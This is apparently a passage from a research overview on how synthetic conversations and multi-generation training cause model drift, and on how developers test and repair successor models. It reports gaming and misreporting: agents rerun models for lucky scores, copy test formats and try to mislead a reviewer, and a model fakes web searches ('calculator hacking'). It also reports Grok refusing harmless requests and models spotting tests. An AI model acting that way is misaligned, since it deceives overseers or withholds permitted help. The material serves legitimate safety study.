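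A strange conversation does not have to make a model less safe. Lopez-Sola and colleagues put finished conversations before harmful requests and compared the models' answers with those they gave without an earlier conversation. The share of safe answers rose clearly for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, less for Grok and hardly at all for GPT-4.1 nano. Both Claude models were already close to the maximum. Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, so part of its gain came from general caution.

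Safety rose more after conversations that ended in bliss than after others, but the two groups came mostly from different models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, which suggests that spiritual content is not essential. After a conversation, the models also agreed more often with moral relativism and with the idea that nature is conscious. Users might not welcome that change, even if the assistant also refused harmful requests more often.

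### When different models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping used debates to find out whether each model has a characteristic ending. Two models debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing for and the other against. The speakers were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed pairs). A program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic, so messages that are similar apart from their topic have similar numbers.

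Conversations by different models started in about the same region and gradually moved apart. To measure the separation at the end, the researchers took a model $A$ and compared the distance to its nearest neighbour with the spread of its own endings:

$$S(A)=\frac{\min_{B}d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

Here $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of $A$'s endings from their centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an ending of $A$ and an ending of $B$. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 as evidence that the models end in separate regions.

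That threshold is too low. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the two centres,

$$d^2(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2,$$

so the score can never fall below 1, and two models with identical endings would each score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. The case for model-specific endings rests more on the other results. Selected models returned to similar regions in three repeated runs, and models also separated when both speakers had the neutral role of discussant.

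When two different models talked to each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the endings the same models reached in self-play. The effect ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness is expected, because the last two messages of one conversation respond to each other, while the self-play endings come from separate conversations.

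In mixed conversations, Claude Haiku moved on average 27% of the way from its own usual ending towards its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. The pairs also moved in directions that neither model had taken alone, so a mixed conversation is not just an average of two styles.

Judge scores for individual traits show which ones a model can pass on to its conversation partner. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite caused the largest increases in flattery. However, copies of one model without assigned sides settled on stable opinions and did not become steadily more extreme, so checking only the opinions in a dialogue would have missed much of the change in style.

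### Agents that forget which side they are on

Drift can also make a speaker abandon its role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate as customers and sellers of cars, hotel rooms and industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions and goals, and could see only the other's messages. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and offered a package. The hotel's agent accepted the offer without correcting the mistake.

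The researchers call this echoing. They used GPT-4o to detect it in more than 2,500 conversations, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. The rate ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in every kind of negotiation, but GPT-4o echoed in 58% of those about cars, 25% of those about hotels and 17% of those about supplies. The Llama 3.1 models echoed in about 10% of conversations, less often than many larger models.

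On average, the first slip came between the seventh and eighth turn. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate only from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success did not solve the problem either.

These slips are easy to miss because the conversations look successful. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues searched only those for echoing. A developer who kept every dialogue that ended in a booking would keep many in which the customer had started acting like the seller.

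Models playing customers slipped out of role more often than models playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training contains more examples of the business side. If so, simulated users are especially likely to slip, because the user's role is less familiar to an assistant. In a training dialogue, the "user" might start to offer advice, and the student would learn to respond to help instead of giving it.

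The researchers also argue that people keep a conversation on course by correcting it. This is plausible, but their experiments did not include people. Roles were more stable in simulated medical consultations, where echoing affected 2% of conversations with GPT-5, 15% to 18% with Gemini 2.5 models, 30% with the smaller Llama, and none with the other models. The clear difference in knowledge and authority between doctor and patient may have helped.

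### Simulated users who are too easy to talk to

A simulated user can stay in its role and still behave unlike a person. Assistants learn to be patient, articulate and cooperative, and they can keep these habits when they play a user. Such a user may explain the whole problem in the first message, read every answer to the end and never get angry. A student model trained on these dialogues gets little practice in asking what a vague request means or in calming a frustrated customer. A simulated user that gives only praise can do more direct harm, as in the experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues in which refusals eroded.

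*Section 7*, another page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of how convincing simulated users are. A model wrote fake user messages from summaries of conversations, then tried to tell the real conversations from the fake ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.19, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13, and Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing.

Because each model judged its own fakes, a high score could mean that it was good at detecting them or bad at writing them. The first explanation is more likely according to the notes, because more capable models improved more at detecting fakes than at writing them. Mythos Preview added realistic details such as long file paths and natural typing errors. But such details do not give a simulated user a real need, and a message can look authentic even when the conversation around it is too easy.

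A capable student may also be able to recognise simulated users during training. It could then learn to behave differently with them than with real users, and its good behaviour in synthetic dialogues would not carry over to real conversations. The experiment did not test this, since it measured recognition and not what a model learns from the dialogues.

### Does training pass the drift on?

Training a model on its own conversations does not automatically make their oddities more common. Suppose a model writes text $y$ after a prompt $x$ using its exact probabilities, and SFT then uses the same prompt. At the start of training, the average push on the weights is

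$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all texts always sum to 1, so raising them in proportion to how often each text occurs has no net effect. Training on a spiritual reply at the end of a long conversation teaches the model to write what it was already likely to write at that point. On average, this doesn't make the model more likely to bring up cosmic unity when somebody asks for a recipe.

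In practice, this balance can break if the prompt changes between when a reply is written and when the student trains on it. For example, if a developer cuts a long conversation into separate exchanges, the student trains on a late, effusive reply without the messages that led to it, and learns to be effusive much earlier in a conversation. Selection by a judge model and repeated training on a small sample can also break the balance.

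Low sampling temperatures remove rare careful answers, and they can also make common conversational habits nearly universal. Suppose a model begins 60% of its replies with thanks and the rest with one other opening. If the developer samples at a temperature of 0.7, thanks will appear in 64% of the training data. If each new student copies the rate in its data and the developer samples from it in the same way, the rate reaches 92% by the fifth round.

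Open Character Training involved some of these conditions. Maiya and colleagues sampled the conversations at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling at 95%. Before training, they removed the constitution from the prompt but kept the statement that the other speaker was an identical copy of the model. They loosely based their procedure for generating the conversations on a public code project, "bliss-attractors", so the dialogues were much like those other researchers use to study drift.

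Maiya and colleagues found that the prose in these conversations was far more varied than in the written self-reflections, and that this variety led to better writing after training and less severe model collapse. In one conversation, sarcastic copies analyzed watching paint dry in detail. Copies that put humanity's flourishing first discussed where emotional support ends and therapy begins, which is closer to the reasoning a developer would want a student to learn.

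The main results do not show what the conversations contributed on their own, because the gains in persona stability and coherence came from adding the reflections and the conversations together. To isolate the effect of the conversations, researchers would have to train one student on the reflections alone and another on both, then compare how they talk to ordinary users. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the data in future work.

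Other evidence is indirect. Roe and colleagues found that a planted tendency to mystical bliss mostly held steady over generations, but their models learned it from answers and documents, not from conversations with themselves. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model could be trained to keep the state it reaches after a dialogue, since that state seemed safer, but they too leave this to future work. Such training would be context distillation with a long conversation as the prompt, and it would probably pass on the effusive style and the shift in beliefs along with the safer answers.

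### Keeping synthetic conversations closer to real ones

The simplest precaution is to keep conversations short. Models often begin to lose their roles around the eighth turn, and many bliss endings appear only later. A fixed limit is crude, though, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 made their rare slips around the third or fourth turn, and studies count turns differently. Letting the speakers stop when they have finished would avoid padding after a natural ending. But a student model trained only on short dialogues gets no practice with long ones, so a developer would still need some long conversations with a real purpose.

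Varying the opening situation adds different subjects and needs, but the experiments suggest that this is not enough on its own. In Ko and Geiping's debates, each model tended towards its own style across 20 topics, even after the researchers removed the topics' average effect. A person or a program should therefore add new information during the conversation as well as at the start. For example, a simulated traveller could learn halfway through that the flight is cancelled, giving the assistant a new problem to deal with.

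Using a different model as the conversation partner can interrupt the feedback between copies of the same model, but it may introduce its own habits. A partner that encourages flattery is a poor choice even if it makes the conversations more varied. Using partners from several developers would reduce the influence of any one partner, unless they share the same bad habit.

To keep agents in their roles, Shekkizhar and colleagues required every message to include a short statement of the speaker's identity in a separate field. This lowered echoing to about 9% in GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Because of technical problems, they did not test it on the Gemini 2.5 models, which include the model with the highest echoing rate. Reminding the agents of their roles every few turns worked less well and made the conversations disorderly. A developer generating training dialogues could use the identity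 field and then remove it, although this changes the text the student sees.

Real user turns address the cause more directly, because people bring their own facts, needs and impatience. First messages are easy to reuse because they do not depend on an earlier answer, but a later message such as "No, I meant the other form" may make no sense after a different answer. A developer can keep the original exchange up to a given user message and have the student write only the next reply, or ask people to continue the conversation with the new model. Asking people costs more, but it shows how they react to the model that will write the next generation's data.

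## Testing a model before it becomes a teacher

A developer can keep a student's faults out of the next generation by finding them before the student generates any training data. This is difficult because a serious failure may be rare, and a growing one may look harmless at first.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a student answers 3,000 test prompts and none of the answers is harmful. By the same calculation as for rare responses in training data, a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would give such a result about 5% of the time. The test therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence but leaves lower ones possible. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the upper limit is

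$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. An assistant has far more users than a surgeon has patients. A failure rate of one in 1,000 answers would mean about 1,000 failures in a million single-answer conversations. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, a developer would need three million answers without a failure.

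The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 questions would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate questions. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a judge model recognises only half of harmful answers, the limit doubles to $6/n$, or one in 500 after 3,000 clean answers.

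A developer can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, then $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 100. The logarithm has halved, so the forecast is 10% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 32% for the riskiest in 100,000.

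Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a chain, a developer could use this method to detect weakening refusals before the student has given any harmful answers. But the developer has to choose which behaviour to test for in advance and use test prompts similar to those the model will receive later.

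### Failures of a new kind

Testers can also estimate how likely the model is to fail in a way that nobody has seen yet. A classic estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 3,000 test sessions contain 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the next session has about a 0.4% chance of showing a new kind.

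Developers often check results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which makes it easier for a lucky streak to mislead them. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived an upper limit on the probability that the next session shows a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer looks. They imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that this probability is at least $u$. In the simplest version, a session without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by $1+u$, and a session with one multiplies it by $u$. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can reject the claim if the stake gets there.

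With $u=0.001$ and no new failures, the stake reaches 20 after 2,998 sessions, which is almost exactly the number the $3/n$ rule gives. The full method averages over different bet sizes and starting times, so a few new failures found early do not make the rest of the test useless.

Li and colleagues tried the test on a dataset of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is still a loose limit. Using an imperfect automatic judge reduced the number of sessions that needed careful checking to 896, but raised the total required to 8,943. Another way of correcting the judge's errors required 6,291 sessions and did not reduce the number of careful checks. The guarantee applies only to the model tested, so each new generation needs its own test.

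### Comparing with a fixed early model

A developer who compares each student only with its immediate teacher can miss slow drift. Suppose the first model complies with 5% of harmful requests, the rate rises by one percentage point with each generation, and the developer tests every model on 1,000 requests. The table shows each change divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference caused by chance. A ratio above about 2 is hard to explain by chance.

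| Generation | Complies with harmful requests | Change from its teacher, in standard errors | Change from the first model, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.6 | 7.6 |

No student looks clearly worse than its teacher, although the tenth complies with three times as many harmful requests as the first model did. Comparing each student with the first model reveals the problem by the third generation. These numbers are invented, but real measurements fluctuate enough to hide changes of this size between generations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The median variation within one release was larger than the median change between neighbouring releases.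 Some of the variation within a release may come from updates to the system prompt.

To compare later models with the first one, the developer has to save the first model and keep the test prompts and sampling settings the same. The judge should stay the same too, because if the newest model always serves as judge, the standards may drift along with the students. If the judge has to change, the developer can have the new one rescore the first model's answers.

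A fixed reference makes the early model's own faults look normal, and it also flags changes that the developer wanted. Comparing the student with its immediate teacher is still useful as a second check, because a sudden difference between them shows which round caused the damage.

### Damage that ordinary tests overlook

Even a well-run comparison will miss a problem it doesn't measure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals, but their scores on mathematics and instruction-following did not reveal it. A developer who checked only those scores would have approved the models as teachers. A standard safety test would have caught the loss. But no standard test would have counted how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, a habit that came to light through users' complaints and a staff member's suggestion.

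Replaying real conversations with a new model can reveal unexpected problems. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found "calculator hacking", in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for information, before GPT-5.1 came out.

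Replays also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is in a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases. They were less good at predicting exact rates. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast, mainly because the test environment did not match the real one. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

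The method is most useful for faults that appear in a single reply. The student continues a conversation that an earlier model helped to write, so the test can miss mistakes that build on the student's own previous answers. The method also needs a very large sample to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million (the probability is just under 10%).

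### Testers with the same blind spots

Adding tests helps less if they all miss the same failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

Dung and Mai examined seven methods for making AI safe and seven conditions under which they might fail. Three methods that fit easily into current training share at least five of these failure conditions: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. For example, all three can fail if a model learns to appear well behaved during training. Their assessment is based on argument rather than experiments, and it is not always consistent. Their overview table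 lists Christiano's IDA as safe from deception and from collusion between models, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai don't analyze safety tests, but the arithmetic applies to these tests as it does to votes among copies of one model. Judges that share an ancestor with the student are more likely to share its blind spots. Using judges from different companies is sensible but may not be enough, as Zhou's experiment with a mixed panel showed.

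A developer can check whether judges share blind spots by adding known failures to the test. Suppose people write 200 harmful answers and each of two judges misses 20 of them. If the judges' errors were independent, both would miss about two of the same answers. If both miss the same 15, the second judge adds little. This check works only for failures that people already know how to recognise, so having people read a sample of ordinary conversations is still worthwhile.

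### Records of where the data came from

Some faults are easier to trace through the history of the training data than through its content. Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass between models through hidden signals in data, and they suggest examining where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. A developer could usefully record the exact checkpoint that wrote each answer, its prompt and sampling settings, and any filters or judges used. Recording the original weights each model came from would also help the developer spot a teacher and student with the same starting point.

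If a teacher later turned out to be faulty, the developer could use such records to find all its answers and have another model rewrite them. But the records would not show whether a teacher has a bad trait, and they would be incomplete for text collected from the web.

Software that detects synthetic text could fill part of this gap. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection of text on three features: how varied its vocabulary is, how many rare phrases it contains, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable it is. The score is

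$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)},$$

where $f$ contains the three measurements, $\mu$ their averages in older human text, and $\Sigma$ how they normally vary together. A high score means the collection differs from ordinary human writing.

The evidence so far comes from very small experiments. On collections that mixed human-written sentences with repetitive templates, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of template text. Vocabulary alone correlated slightly better, at 0.97, probably because the templates were so repetitive. Myakala and colleagues have not yet tested text from several generations of models. Their method is also slow without graphics processors, taking roughly 150 to 290 days on one processor core per billion tokens.

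A developer running a chain already knows that most of the training data is synthetic, so SynthSentry could be more useful for checking the supposedly human text mixed in to limit drift. It does not look for particular traits, so it could give similar scores to honest and flattering answers from the same model.

### Using models to repair the student

If a test does find a problem, other models may be able to fix it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to improve small open models. They worked on ten failures, one at a time:

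- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, where a trick gets the model to help with a harmful request
- prompt injection, where the model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that the source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, where the model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
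- concealing uncertainty

Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on the model for about half an hour, saw the test scores and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and 74% of their methods used text written by the model under repair. Many of the repairs were therefore a form of self-training.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human proposal on each. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts.

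Another experiment more closely resembled one model generation training the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The repaired version scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The agents need a score to raise, so they can't repair a failure that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues identify new and rare failures as a gap in their approach. The repairs may also cause damage. The capability check rejected a method only if the repaired model scored clearly below the original, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but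 it's unlikely that all ten were. If a developer repaired every generation this way and compared each model only with its version just before the repair, the losses could add up unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents tried, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents copied a test's format into the training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed the cases, was checking the work of other copies of itself and may have missed some.

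A developer can make the same mistake as the agents without meaning to cheat. Suppose a faulty student has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test. If the developer trains 20 equally faulty versions and uses any that passes as the next teacher, at least one will pass about 64% of the time. Testing each version that passes again on new prompts would expose most of these lucky passes.
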